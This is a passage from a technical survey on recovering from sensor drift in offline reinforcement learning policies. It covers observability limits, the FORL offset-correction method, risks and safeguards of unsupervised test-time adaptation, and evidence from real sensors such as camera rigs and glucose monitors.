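The open plane is a case of *symmetry*. If shifting the true state changes neither the dynamics nor the readings, no amount of data can reveal the shift. *Visual-Inertial Navigation* (2019) lists four such shifts for a vehicle that navigates with a camera and motion sensors, three in global position and one in heading. *Rank Conditions for Observability and Controllability for Time-varying Nonlinear Systems* (2020) explains that heading is ambiguous because gravity stays the same when the vehicle turns about the vertical axis, and notes that knowing a landmark's position in advance removes the ambiguity about global position. *Nonlinear Observability via Koopman Analysis* (2019) extends the analysis to discrete symmetries, which formalize the case of repeated walls. Under its assumptions, systems with a mirror symmetry are always ambiguous, while some with only rotational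 symmetry are not.

*Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction* (2026) proves a related limit for constant errors in a forecasting model. With linear dynamics, some of these errors produce the true trajectory shifted by a constant that doesn't affect the observations, so no method can detect them from observations alone. With nonlinear dynamics, the effect of a shift can vary from place to place (a wall is an extreme example), which can make the error identifiable.

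The same reasoning gives a simple test for sensor offsets. If the dynamics are s′ = Ms + a, a shift z in the true state is invisible exactly when Mz = z. For a robot that coasts freely, this holds for a shift in position but not for one in velocity. If its speed sensor reads 0.7 while its position changes by 0.5 per step, the speed sensor is 0.2 too high. Position offsets can also be visible without walls. Suppose a spring pulls the robot towards 0, so that s′ = 0.9s + a. Substituting s = o − b gives

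b = 10·(o′ − 0.9·o − a),

so one step reveals the offset. However, an error of 0.05 in the predicted movement becomes an error of 0.5 in the offset, and a weaker spring would make this worse.

A robot doesn't always need to know its exact state to choose the best action. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) calls the best action identifiable if all the situations that fit the evidence share at least one best action. A robot that may be in column 3 or column 7 can push north without finding out which, provided north is right in both. If two equally likely situations need different actions, any decision rule has an error rate of at least (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of evidence they produce. TV is 0 for identical distributions, which makes the error rate at least 50%, and 1 for distributions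 that never overlap. With TV = 0.6, at least 20% of decisions are wrong. Jhawar and Wang apply this to choosing an update for an image classifier, but the argument holds for other decisions too.

Their experiments also show how a method can discard evidence it needs. Presenting the same images in a different order changed the best choice of update in 157 of 270 pairs on one benchmark and in 33 of 36 on another. A summary that ignored the order could not detect this. When a position sensor drifts, the order of its readings contains the information about movement, so a method that compares only the overall distribution of readings with that of the log loses this information.

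None of these results gives a guarantee for offline policies under changing offsets. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimated values after denoising, but they assume independent noise at every step and agents that learn from rewards.

### Scaling, swapped channels and moving offsets

The table extends the two examples to other changes. In it, Δs is the robot's true movement in one step, and each push has the same effect as in training.

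| Change in the sensor | Change in the reading | What an open plane reveals | What walls can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant position offset | Δs | Nothing | The offset |
| Scaling by c | c·Δs | c, and so the true position | A check on c |
| Scaling and offset | c·Δs | c only | The offset |
| Two swapped channels | Δs with two entries swapped | The swap, and so the true position | Nothing further |
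| Offset that jumps now and then | Δs, except at the jumps | The size of each jump | The current offset |
| Offset that changes freely at every step | Δs plus an unknown amount | Nothing | Nothing through this sensor |

Scaling is easier to identify than an offset. If a push should move the robot by 0.40 columns and the reading changes by 0.48, then c = 1.2, and dividing the reading by 1.2 recovers the true position. This fails if the floor may also have changed, since less friction could explain the 0.48 equally well. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) criticises PAD, Hansen and colleagues' method of updating the encoder, for treating a change in physics as a change in perception. The robot can use walls to tell the two explanations apart. The end columns of the eight-column corridor are seven columns apart regardless of friction, so if the robot measures 8.4 columns between them, its sensor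 reads 20% high.

Swapped channels are also easy to detect when they respond to different actions. If a push east changes the north–south reading, someone has probably swapped the connectors. Detecting this requires the policy's log, which records how each channel used to respond. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) considers a learner that has no such log and must discover the state variables from observations alone. It counts the variables as identified even if their order and scale remain unknown, but a policy trained on the original channels would need both.

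*From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) proves that if two hidden states produce identical readings, no estimator can reliably recover a general model of the system, even if the states can be named in any way. The corridor robot avoids this problem because the log already shows how the world behaves, so only the offset is unknown.

Changes between readings remain useful if the offset jumps only occasionally. Suppose a push should move the robot by 0.4, but the reading changes by 2.4. In open space, the offset has risen by 2, and the robot can still use earlier evidence after adding 2 to its old estimate of the offset. But if the offset can change by any amount at every step, each sequence of readings fits every possible route, and the robot can only add up its own pushes. *Simultaneous Input and State Estimation for Linear Time-Varying Continuous-Time Stochastic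 Systems* (Yong, Zhu and Frazzoli, 2016) proves a similar limit for unknown inputs that change over time. Its filters need either an extra measurement with information about the state's rate of change or inputs that vary smoothly.

### FORL without past offsets

FORL normally combines the robot's movements with forecasts based on true offsets from earlier episodes. Ada and colleagues also tested it without any true offsets, which is the most direct test of recovery without labels. In one version, the policy acts on a state sampled from the diffusion model alone. In another, the forecaster, Lag-Llama, predicts the next offsets from those the diffusion model estimated in past episodes. The policy can use these forecasts directly or after FORL's closest-match step. The table gives normalised scores averaged over the five time series.

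| Task | Uncorrected | Diffusion model alone | Forecasts from own estimates | The same with closest match | FORL with true past offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D medium | 10.0 | 57.1 | 27.1 | 35.4 | 74.1 |
| Maze2D large | 3.5 | 9.8 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 38.8 |
| AntMaze umaze | 16.1 | 53.6 | 27.1 | 48.1 | 75.1 |
| AntMaze medium | 18.9 | 5.0 | 20.7 | 33.7 | 48.7 |
| AntMaze large | 6.0 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 10.4 | 34.6 |

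Recovery from movement alone works fairly well in Maze2D medium and AntMaze umaze. In the two large mazes it raises the score by only about six points, and in AntMaze medium it does worse than no correction on all five series. Across all five mazes, the diffusion model alone averages 27.4. Forecasts from true past offsets alone average 28.7, and FORL, which combines the two, averages 54.3.

The diffusion model's score hardly depends on the offsets. Across all five series, it ranges from 52.8 to 60.5 in Maze2D medium and from 3.3 to 6.7 in AntMaze medium. This is expected because a constant offset cancels out of the movements. The two tasks have the same layout, so the walls can't explain why the AntMaze scores are so much lower. The four-legged robot's movements may be harder to interpret than those of a point that accelerates directly. The estimate can also jump between candidate regions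 from one step to the next, which could confuse a policy more than a constant error would. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

In the closer study of one large-maze task, the average position error was 5.51 units for raw readings, 3.68 for sampling from the diffusion model alone, and 0.87 for FORL with true past offsets. The largest error with the diffusion model alone was 9.94 units.

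Pooling estimates over time should help, because the offset is constant within an episode. But when Ada and colleagues averaged the estimated offsets within each episode, the score in Maze2D medium was 45.5, below the 57.1 for single samples. Averaging is a poor way to combine separate candidates, though. For example, if the candidates are −2 and +3 at one step and +3 and +6 at a later one, only +3 fits both steps, but the average is 2.5. A filter like Peng and Weikersdorfer's, which keeps each candidate until a later movement contradicts it, would find +3. Ada and colleagues didn't test such a filter, so their results may underestimate how well the offset can be recovered from movement alone.

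Forecasting from the system's own estimates adds no new measurements, but it can help if offsets follow a pattern, because evidence from one episode then helps predict the offset in the next. With closest match, this version scored far higher than the diffusion model alone in AntMaze medium and lower in the other four mazes. A wrong estimate can make later estimates wrong too, because it becomes part of the history used to forecast them. A simpler variant guesses that the next offset will be near the median estimate from the previous episode. In AntMaze umaze, this variant scored 75.8 with one series and 2.0 with another.

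### How the gain depends on the forecast

When true past offsets are available, the benefit of adding movement evidence varies greatly with the series. The table gives average errors in the estimated state across the five mazes.

| Source of offsets | Forecast alone | FORL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, hourly version | 3.00 | 2.69 | 10.2% |
| Electricity, original version | 3.66 | 2.29 | 37.4% |
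| Electricity, third version | 4.29 | 1.87 | 56.5% |
| Australian electricity demand | 4.56 | 3.32 | 27.0% |
| Exchange rates | 5.45 | 5.21 | 4.3% |

The best forecasts leave FORL less to correct, and the worst may not include any value near the true offset for it to choose. But average forecast error doesn't fully explain the results. The third electricity series and the Australian series have similar forecast errors, yet the reduction is twice as large for the electricity series. FORL is also more accurate on that electricity series than on the hourly series, which has the best forecasts. Having at least one forecast close to the truth probably matters more than having the mean close to it.

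### Offsets that change every 50 steps

In a further experiment, the offset changes every 50 steps, and the true values become available only after the episode. Each change appears as a false movement, so FORL's 128-step window in Maze2D contains two or three of them, and its 256-step window in AntMaze contains five or six.

| Task | Uncorrected | Diffusion model alone | Forecast alone | FORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
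| Maze2D medium | 8.7 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 73.3 |
| AntMaze umaze | 38.7 | 51.2 | 69.3 | 80.8 |
| AntMaze medium | 17.2 | 24.6 | 51.5 | 54.1 |
| AntMaze large | 5.2 | 9.8 | 21.0 | 37.6 |

FORL has the highest average in all four mazes, so a few false movements don't ruin the estimates. Most of the improvement over the results with constant offsets comes from the forecasts. Across the mazes, the forecast alone improves from 34 with constant offsets to 47 with changing ones, possibly because a bad forecast affects only 50 steps when offsets change, instead of the whole episode. The diffusion model alone stays at about 32 or 33. FORL's lead over the forecast alone shrinks from 24 points to about 14.

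Combining the forecast with the diffusion model can also reduce performance. With the Australian series in Maze2D medium, FORL scored 17.8, compared with 29.7 for the forecast alone, 55.7 for the diffusion model alone and 31.6 for the uncorrected policy. The experiment also doesn't test faster changes. If the offset changed every five steps, about a fifth of the movements in the window would be false. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) studies this kind of limit as *recovery complexity*, which concerns how quickly a system can return to good performance after a change.

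### What a deployment has to supply

These tests support recovery without labels only in some mazes, and only under conditions that an engineer can check. The robot needs a log from the same surroundings, because its movements reveal its position only if the walls have not moved. The faulty sensor must still measure changes correctly, or have a fault that the robot can work out. The route must also pass walls or other features that distinguish the candidate positions early enough to be useful. An engineer could replay recorded routes and count how many positions fit the movements after 50, 100 or 200 steps, without needing sensor faults or new trials.

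If the robot's movements leave too many possible positions, it needs other information. FORL uses a record of true past offsets, which have to be measured, for example at a charging dock with a known position. A robot that visits the dock every evening builds up a history for the forecaster but still has to predict the next morning's offset. A robot that starts every episode at the dock can calculate the offset from its first reading. If the offset stays constant during the episode, that robot needs neither a forecaster nor a diffusion model.

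## When adaptation does worse than leaving the policy alone

A robot that can't measure its offset at a dock has to act on an estimate, and a bad estimate can do more harm than using the raw reading. FORL raises the average score for every pairing of task and base policy that Ada and colleagues tested. But each average covers five time series, so it doesn't show whether adapting a given policy is safe on a robot whose sensors drift in one particular way.

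### Where FORL lowers the score

Ada and colleagues compared FORL with the uncorrected policy under constant offsets in 80 combinations of task, base policy and time series. FORL scored lower in the six combinations below. They tested significance at the 5% level with Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups without assuming equal variance.

| Task | Time series | Base policy | Uncorrected | Forecast alone | FORL | Is FORL significantly lower than uncorrected? |
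|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D medium | Australian electricity | RORL | 80.7 | 57.9 | 52.7 | Yes |
| Maze2D medium | Australian electricity | TD3+BC | 37.4 | 16.2 | 22.1 | Yes |
| Maze2D medium | Australian electricity | IQL | 39.5 | 16.0 | 19.5 | Yes |
| Kitchen | Exchange rates | DQL | 18.5 | 2.8 | 10.3 | Yes |
| Kitchen | Australian electricity | DQL | 16.6 | 7.2 | 12.0 | No |
| AntMaze medium | Australian electricity | IQL | 18.3 | 21.0 | 17.7 | No |

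The three Maze2D losses are large, but they share the same offsets, forecasts and diffusion model, so they are closer to one case than to three. The statistically significant loss in the kitchen is less certain, because 80 comparisons tested at the 5% level will usually produce a few significant differences by chance.

A correction replaces the offset b with the remaining error b − b̂, where b̂ is the estimated offset. The remaining error is smaller than the original only if b̂ lies between 0 and 2b. For example, the agent on the line earns its full reward as long as its error stays below 0.5 in magnitude, so an offset of 0.4 doesn't reduce its long-run reward. If a forecaster estimates the offset at 1.0, the correction leaves an error of −0.6, and the agent ends up with no reward. Correction is therefore riskiest when the policy already performs well despite the offset and the forecast is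 poor.

Both conditions seem to apply to the Australian series in Maze2D medium. Uncorrected IQL scores 39.5 with this series and at most 10.1 with any other, while uncorrected RORL scores 80.7, compared with 33.7 to 60.9 with the others. The forecasts for this series are also the second worst of the five. Yet adaptation raises DQL's score from 30.2 to 63.3 in the same setting, so the outcome also depends on the base policy, though the experiments don't show why.

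Subtracting the forecast alone is riskier. It lowers the score in 12 of the 80 combinations, all with the Australian or exchange-rate series. With the Australian series, DQL falls from 16.2 to 2.4 in Maze2D large, and Flow Q-learning falls from 22.7 to 1.3 in OGBench's large AntMaze. With exchange rates, RORL falls from 60.9 to 10.0 in Maze2D medium. FORL, which also uses the robot's movements, brings these scores to 42.9, 24.3 and 61.2. It turns seven of the 12 losses into gains, though RORL's gain in Maze2D medium is only 0.3 points.

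A more cautious correction would subtract only part of the forecast, k·b̂, with k between 0 and 1. Suppose the offset varies around zero with standard deviation σ_b, and the forecast has an independent error with standard deviation σ_e. The mean squared error after the correction is

(1 − k)²σ_b² + k²σ_e²,

which is smallest at k = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_e²). With σ_b = 1 and σ_e = 1.5, subtracting the whole forecast raises the mean squared error from 1 to 2.25, while subtracting 31% of it lowers the error to 0.69. A system that later learns its true offsets, as FORL's does, could estimate both standard deviations from its own history. Ada and colleagues did not test a partial correction. It might also raise the score less than the error suggests, because an error that is smaller but still wider than a corridor can send the robot the wrong way.

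### Robust training combined with correction

If robust training were enough, an engineer could avoid these risks by deploying a robustly trained policy without adapting it. RORL is one such policy, which learns to act similarly when its sensor readings differ slightly. The table gives average scores for four base policies across the five time series.

| Base policy | Medium, uncorrected | Medium, forecast alone | Medium, FORL | Large, uncorrected | Large, forecast alone | Large, FORL |
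|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQL | 10.0 | 37.2 | 74.1 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 38.8 |
| IQL | 9.6 | 17.4 | 29.5 | 2.9 | 10.7 | 29.1 |
| TD3+BC | 8.3 | 15.5 | 25.8 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 34.4 |
| RORL | 50.0 | 62.8 | 97.0 | 2.8 | 21.6 | 71.9 |

In the large maze, uncorrected RORL is no better than the other policies, so robust training alone is not enough there. Once FORL corrects the readings, however, RORL scores nearly twice as high as DQL. In the medium maze, uncorrected RORL beats IQL and TD3+BC even when FORL corrects their readings. If an engineer can use only robust training or FORL, the better choice therefore depends on the maze.

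A likely reason the combination works well is that FORL reduces the error to a size that RORL can tolerate. RORL's smoothing probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because FORL's remaining errors are much larger than the boxes of perturbed states RORL used. In these mazes, the boxes had a radius of at most 0.03 standard deviations, or about 0.07 columns in the eight-column maze used earlier. RORL also trained for three million steps, compared with one million for DQL, so it may have learned to cross the maze better, and a better policy would gain more from the same correction.

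Adding FORL to RORL can also hurt performance. It raises RORL's average in the medium maze by 47 points, but it has the largest loss in the first table, 28 points with the Australian series.

### How unsupervised updates go wrong

A bad estimate at one step doesn't damage FORL's networks, because they stay fixed, but methods that update the policy's weights can make a mistake permanent.

TARL's main signal is entropy, which is low when the policy is confident. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, and x is the first action's score minus the second's. The first action has probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If an update acts directly on x, a step that lowers entropy changes it by

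η·x·p·(1 − p),

where η is the step size. This change has the same sign as x, so whichever action is ahead moves further ahead. With η = 1, a wrong action that starts at 60% reaches 90% after ten updates on the same reading. Updates on that reading alone can never reverse the order.

The damage can spread because the network uses the same weights for every reading. A policy that always takes the same action has the lowest possible entropy. Image classifiers can likewise end up putting every image in one class, and *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) identifies this trivial solution as the source of entropy minimization's instability. On long streams of images, accuracy can fall to a few per cent and stay there, according to *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026). *RDumb++* (2026) describes the same problem in Tent, an early entropy minimization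 method that works well when changes are mild or brief. A robot stuck against a wall would be especially bad for such a method, because hundreds of nearly identical readings would all push the weights the same way.

Alfarra and colleagues found Tent ineffective on a simulated robot walking over rocky ground. OPEX, which shifts each action towards a higher Q-value without changing the weights, failed there too. They point out that a single robot collects strongly correlated readings over a short time, whereas training in simulation uses data from many robots at once.

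When a policy adapts by minimizing a prediction loss, as in PAD, its return can fall along with the loss. PAD updates the policy's encoder so that an extra head can predict the robot's own actions. Suppose the position sensor is accurate, the encoder passes the position on unchanged, and the extra head takes the change in position as its prediction of the push. Someone then waxes the floor, and a push of 0.40 moves the robot by 0.48 columns. The prediction is now 0.08 too high, a squared error of 0.0064. The update could remove this error by multiplying the encoder's position feature by 0.40/0.48 ≈ 0.83, but the policy would then receive 5 when the robot is in column 6, although the sensor reading was correct. Adjusting the extra head instead would be harmless, but either change brings the loss to zero, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor the harmless one.

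Oswald's master's thesis at Duke University, *Extending Test-Time Domain Adaptation to Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2025), measured this kind of failure. It used auxiliary tasks to adapt continuous-control policies trained online with soft actor-critic. The policies could overfit to the auxiliary task during deployment, which severely reduced their performance on the control task. The risk was greatest when a policy had to adapt to several new environments in sequence.

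This result is hard to reconcile with the gains that Hansen and colleagues reported for PAD, which they also tested with soft actor-critic. The difference may be due to how long the updates last. PAD's updates accumulate only until the episode ends, while Oswald's worst results came from adapting to one environment after another. That can't be the full explanation, because PAD's action-prediction task also lowered returns in all four altered versions of Hansen and colleagues' maze game. It is safer to test an auxiliary task on the particular control task before relying on it.

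Errors can also build up because an adapting policy influences its own training data. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) isolated this effect in language models that learn from text they have just generated. Over streams of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), models of three sizes became worse at predicting text written by people. When a frozen model generated the training text instead, over 98% of the damage disappeared at the two smaller sizes. The same kind of update could still help when the text was real, so updating alone was not the cause. A few runs accounted for most of the large failures, which an average would partly hide.

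A robot's feedback loop is probably weaker, since physics determines the result of each push. But the policy still controls where the robot goes. If an update wrongly biases the policy towards north, the robot collects more readings from the north of the maze and fewer that might correct the mistake. The equivalent of using a frozen model would be to run the robot on the base policy while a copy learns from the readings. This would break the loop, but the robot would still make the base policy's errors while the copy learned.

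### Updates that did no harm

Updates that follow a critic have a better record. Alfarra and colleagues list 21 simulated settings with extra weight, difficult ground or both, across three types of robot. TEMPO beat the unadapted policy in all 21. Plain maximisation of the critic's value beat the unadapted policy in 20 and tied with it in one.

They also checked whether adaptation hurts performance under normal conditions. After a long series of increasingly heavy weights, they put the simulated robot back on flat ground with no weight, and the adapted policies immediately performed as well as the original. When nothing had changed in the first place, the reward was 25.6 with or without adaptation.

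This is good evidence that unsupervised updates don't necessarily make a policy worse. It doesn't show that the same holds under sensor drift, because these policies learned online and the critic received accurate readings throughout. Alfarra and colleagues warn that adaptation may work less well if the critic's estimates are badly wrong.

### Detecting drift before adapting

A robot could adapt its policy only when it detects a change, which would reduce unnecessary updates but not eliminate them. Suppose sensors drift in 100 of 1,000 episodes, and a detector catches 90% of these but raises a false alarm in 5% of the others. It triggers adaptation in 90 episodes with drift and 45 without, so a third of all adaptations take place with accurate sensors. The adaptation method still has to be harmless when the sensors haven't drifted.

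FORL matched the uncorrected policy when Ada and colleagues set the offsets to zero, but that was probably an easy test. If the past offsets were also zero, the forecaster would likely have predicted zero. A harder test would be a sensor that a technician recalibrates overnight. After a week of readings two columns too high, the forecaster may predict another offset of +2, and in Maze2D FORL would then subtract two columns from correct readings for the first 128 steps.

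### Limiting what can change

Xu and colleagues restrict TARL's updates to the normalisation layers and limit the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original. A divergence of D allows the probability of any action to change by at most √(D/2), so a limit of 0.02 allows a change of at most 0.1. A correct action that starts at 0.9 therefore keeps a probability of at least 0.8, but so does a wrong action that starts at 0.9 because of a false reading, and the updates can't correct that error.

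Limiting how far a policy can move from its starting point helps when the signal it adapts to is bad, but worsens performance when the signal is good. In Alfarra and colleagues' tests with a weight on the robot's calf, for example, the policy did best with no penalty for leaving its starting point.

Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, limit changes in a different way. Their agents learn a world model online, then keep training it and the policy on new observations during each test episode. Half of every training batch comes from the original training data, to prevent overfitting to the few new observations. The encoder stays fixed, and each episode starts from the original weights. In their largest two-dimensional maze, this raised the score of an agent with a world model called R2I from 171.6 to 244.3.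 In a smaller maze, where R2I already did well, the score barely changed, from 200.3 to 199.2.

The agents in these tests had to remember the layout of a new maze, and they received rewards. These safeguards suit changes in the maze better than changes in the sensor. An offline policy comes with a log, so an engineer could mix old and new data in the same way, but with a drifting sensor, training on the log would teach the network an observation function that no longer applies. Freezing the encoder could also prevent the necessary repair, because a changed sensor affects the input first.

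### Resetting the weights

Resetting discards the accumulated updates by restoring the saved weights. A method called RDumb does this at fixed intervals, typically every 1,000 steps. *RDumb++* notes that resets on a fixed schedule can discard useful adaptation or come after the model has collapsed.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) instead resets when the model's predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes. It resets more layers when the concentration is further above its long-term level, so a mild problem doesn't erase everything the model has learned. *Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* runs two models together and scores the reliability of each without labels. It resets a model when a fast running average of its score falls too far below a slow one, relative to the score's normal variation.

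A detector that compares a fast and a slow average of the score catches sudden collapse much better than gradual collapse. Suppose the fast average gives each new value a weight of 0.1, the slow one gives it a weight of 0.01, and the gap between them normally varies by about 0.1. If the score suddenly drops by 1, the averages are about 0.3 apart after four batches, which is easy to notice. But if the score declines by 0.001 per batch, the gap never exceeds 0.09, which is within the normal variation, even after 1,000 batches have lowered the score by a full point.

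The evidence for these triggers comes from classifiers and may not carry over to control. A stream of images usually contains many classes, so a classifier that predicts only one of them is probably failing. But a robot in a long corridor may correctly choose "east" for 200 steps, and a trigger based on how concentrated the outputs are could reset a policy that is working well. A reset also restores only the weights. A classifier's mistakes don't affect the next image, but a robot that has driven off a ledge will still be there after the reset.

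### Falling back to the base policy

The simplest safeguard is to switch adaptation off when it does worse than the base policy. Comparing the two usually requires rewards, but in FORL's setting the true offsets become known at the end of each block of episodes. An engineer can then check whether correcting with the estimated offsets left smaller errors than no correction would have. If not, the robot can use raw readings in the next block.

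On the Australian series, FORL improved DQL's performance but worsened IQL's, even though it used the same forecasts and diffusion model with both. A rule based on estimation error would probably make the same choice for both policies and be wrong for one of them. An engineer with a simulator could instead replay past offsets with the actual base policy and compare its scores with and without adaptation.

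FORL could also include zero in its list of forecast offsets. The closest-match rule could then select the raw reading when the robot's movements support it. Ada and colleagues tested neither kind of fallback.

### Computing cost and delay

TEMPO needs little enough memory and computing power to run on a robot. Alfarra and colleagues store about 16,000 readings of 49 numbers each, roughly 3 MiB, and make one update every 128 steps. On their physical robot, adaptation used one of four processor cores. With the batch size from their simulations, however, the first update needs about 2,000 readings. At the robot's 50 steps per second, collecting them takes 40 seconds, during which a robot with a sudden fault depends on the base policy. Smaller batches also worked well in simulation and would shorten the wait.

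Burchi and colleagues update at every step, which takes far more computation. Keeping the encoder and the decoder, which turns features back into images, fixed during these updates reduced the running time significantly without lowering the score.

Ada and colleagues report a total of about 7,300 GPU-hours for all their published experiments on FORL, but that total doesn't show how long one step takes. In Maze2D medium, each state estimate needs 20 sequential denoising passes, and DQL needs another 10 to choose the action. At 50 steps per second, all 30 passes would have to finish within 20 milliseconds, or about 0.7 milliseconds each.

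## Whether simulated results hold on physical systems

Ada and colleagues ran FORL only in simulators, which wait for each action however long it takes to compute. They created the sensor drift by adding offsets to perfect readings. Nearly all the evidence on offline policies with faulty sensors comes from experiments like these. Whether it applies to physical systems depends on whether real sensor faults resemble the simulated ones in kind and size.

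### Electricity demand as a substitute for sensor drift

To turn a time series into offsets, Ada and colleagues first rescale each value x:

x′ = (x − mean) / (max − min),

where the mean, maximum and minimum come from the part of the series before the forecast. They then stretch x′ to the range of the state variable. Suppose electricity demand has varied between 4,000 and 8,000 megawatts, with a mean of 6,000. A demand of 7,000 gives x′ = 0.25. If the stretch multiplies x′ by the width of the range, this is an offset of two columns in a maze eight columns wide. In the D4RL mazes, the first two series in each dataset supply the offsets for the robot's two position coordinates.

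This is in some respects a better test of drift than random noise. The offsets can jump between episodes without following a simple formula, and neither the policy nor the diffusion model trains on them. Electricity demand also rises and falls with the time of day, and the error of a temperature-sensitive joint sensor might do the same.

But the rescaling removes the original size of the variation. An exchange rate that moved by 2% and an electricity demand that doubled would both produce offsets about as wide as the maze, so the offsets' size reflects the maze rather than any sensor. The tests with smaller offsets partly address this problem, because uncorrected policies already did much worse at a quarter of full scale. But in a maze eight columns wide, even those offsets vary over about two columns, which is a lot for a working position sensor.

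The offsets also ignore physical connections between sensors. In the cube task, joint angles and the gripper position follow different series. A physical arm usually calculates its gripper position from its joint angles, so an error in one joint produces a particular error in the gripper position. On the one-metre arm from the earlier example, a joint reading 0.01 radians too high shifts the reported gripper position by one centimetre, in a direction that depends on where the arm points. A constant offset in the joint reading therefore produces a changing offset in the gripper position. FORL could probably tolerate this when the joint error is this small, since a gripper movement of 10 cm would be wrong by only about 1 mm. The Australian dataset contains only five series for the task's 17 shifted readings, so the first, sixth, eleventh and sixteenth readings all follow the same series, whether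 or not they are physically connected.

The robot's behaviour does not affect the simulated drift. A physical robot can heat its sensors by working hard or knock them loose in a collision, so a policy that keeps driving into walls may cause more drift.

### Drift in real sensors

*RoboCap* (2026) reports calibration errors from 150 deployed units of a first-person camera rig that collects data for robot learning. Heat and mechanical stress degrade the factory calibration, mainly by rotating the cameras relative to one another. At a distance of 0.65 metres, a one-pixel error in the shift between two cameras' images changes the estimated depth by about 1 cm. Depth error grows with the square of the distance, so the same one-pixel error would change the estimate by about 4 cm at 1.3 metres. A constant depth offset can't represent an error that varies with distance. The 1 cm error is under 2%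 of 0.65 metres, far smaller in relative terms than FORL's offsets, but it could still make a gripper miss a thin handle.

Glucose sensors provide better evidence of how error changes over time, and automatic insulin pumps act on their readings. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Shows High Accuracy within 6 Hours*, tested sensors under the skin of 18 intensive-care patients and recalibrated them against blood every 12 hours. The readings differed from laboratory values by an average of 8.8% in the first six hours after calibration and 14.4% overall. If the measurements were spread evenly across the 12 hours, the average error in the second six hours was about 20%. This resembles FORL's setting because blood samples reveal the true error only at intervals, and a controller has to act without knowing it in between.

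Part of the error in glucose sensors behaves like a constant offset. *Differences Between Flash Glucose Monitor and Fingerprick Measurements* found that individual biases persisted from day 2 to day 7, although the negative ones seemed to shrink. The study had no laboratory reference, so the fingerprick meters may have contributed to the bias, but its authors think this is unlikely.

Other parts of the error multiply the reading instead of adding to it. *Calibration of Minimally Invasive Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* shows a raw signal that drifts because the sensor's sensitivity changes. *Matrix materials as functional enablers in metabolite sensing* describes a pilot study in which sensitivity also varied by 8.3% between sensors in the body. A sensor that reads 8.3% low is off by 0.4 millimoles per litre at a true level of 5 and by 1.2 at 15. If a nurse measured the error at 5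 and added 0.4 to every later reading, the result at 15 would still be 0.8 too low.

These sensors also lag because they measure glucose in the fluid under the skin, not in the blood. The calibration review simulates this lag with a time constant of 11 minutes, so 11 minutes after a sudden rise in blood glucose, the fluid has completed about 63% of its own rise. *Continuous glucose monitoring in neonates* warns that drift can keep a reading constant while blood glucose is falling. FORL assumes that the sensor measures changes correctly, so it would treat the constant reading as no change in blood glucose.

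Some sensors drift very little. In *Accurate Post-Calibration Predictions for Noninvasive Glucose Measurements in People*, the typical error of an optical sensor rose from 1.68 to 1.84 millimoles per litre over 15 days, averaged over 160 people. Correcting the drift would help little with this sensor, because most of the error was present from the start.

None of these measurements comes from a building or an industrial plant. Offline policies could be useful there because the control systems already keep long logs.

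### Evidence from systems in operation

There appears to be no published case in which engineers trained a policy offline, deployed it and recorded its performance before and after a sensor change. The closest physical tests are PAD's robot-arm trials and the masked-training trials, but PAD's policy learned online, and the policy in the masked-training trials probably did too.

The evidence from physical systems is better for calibration methods that work separately from the policy. *Checkerboard No More* (2026) presents HECK, which uses joint readings to determine the robot arm's shape, then finds the camera position from which that shape matches the visible part of the arm. In 25 laboratory sequences, the experimenters moved the camera by 6 to 55 cm, and HECK's error fell below 3 cm within four frames in 23 of them. HECK did worst on a dataset where much of the robot was often out of view.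 It also needs correct joint readings, so an offset in one could shift its estimate of the camera's position.

*Online Joint Calibration of Steering Offset and Planar LiDAR Extrinsics* (2026) tests a method that estimates a steering offset together with the alignment of a laser scanner. The tests ran over several days on two wheeled robots that other teams were also using and often taking apart, so the hardware changed in unplanned ways. The experimenters also deliberately miscalibrated the steering and examined how the correction affected the robot's distance from its intended path. Their evidence on accuracy is indirect because they had no external positioning system.

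*RoboCap-10k* (2026), a later paper on the camera rig, recalibrates the rotations of the rig's six cameras in every recording session by matching points visible in several cameras. Afterwards, the average matching error was below one pixel on every device. The matches can't determine the distance between two cameras, so the method keeps the distances from the factory calibration.

These methods compare the drifting sensor with something else on the robot, so they don't need to forecast the next offset. When this comparison is possible, the policy may never receive a large offset. FORL is more useful when the robot has nothing to compare the sensor with.

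### Calculating how much error a policy tolerates

Engineers can also calculate before deployment how much sensor error a policy could withstand. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* for problems with a finite number of states, actions and sensor readings. Their method requires the policy to be a *finite-state controller*, which is a set of memory nodes. Each node specifies an action, and a rule picks the next node after each reading.

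The user supplies the expected probability Z₀(o | a, s′) of each reading o when action a leads to state s′, and the largest acceptable loss Δ. The method finds the largest δ for which

V(Z₀) − V(Z) ≤ Δ whenever |Z(o | a, s′) − Z₀(o | a, s′)| ≤ δ for all o, a and s′,

where V is the policy's expected return. Suppose a sensor gives the right reading 90% of the time and one particular wrong reading 10% of the time. With δ = 0.2, the right reading could have any probability from 70% to 100%.

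A larger δ only adds possible sensors, so the worst return can't improve as δ grows. The algorithm, Robust Interval Search, can therefore find the largest δ with an acceptable loss by halving the range at each step. It tries δ = 0.5, then 0.25 if the worst loss was too large or 0.75 if it was acceptable. After 24 halvings, it has located this limit to within one ten-millionth. To find the worst loss for a given δ, it uses a Markov chain that alternates between a change of state and a new reading. At each reading, the algorithm shifts as much probability as δ allows towards the readings that lead to the lowest return.

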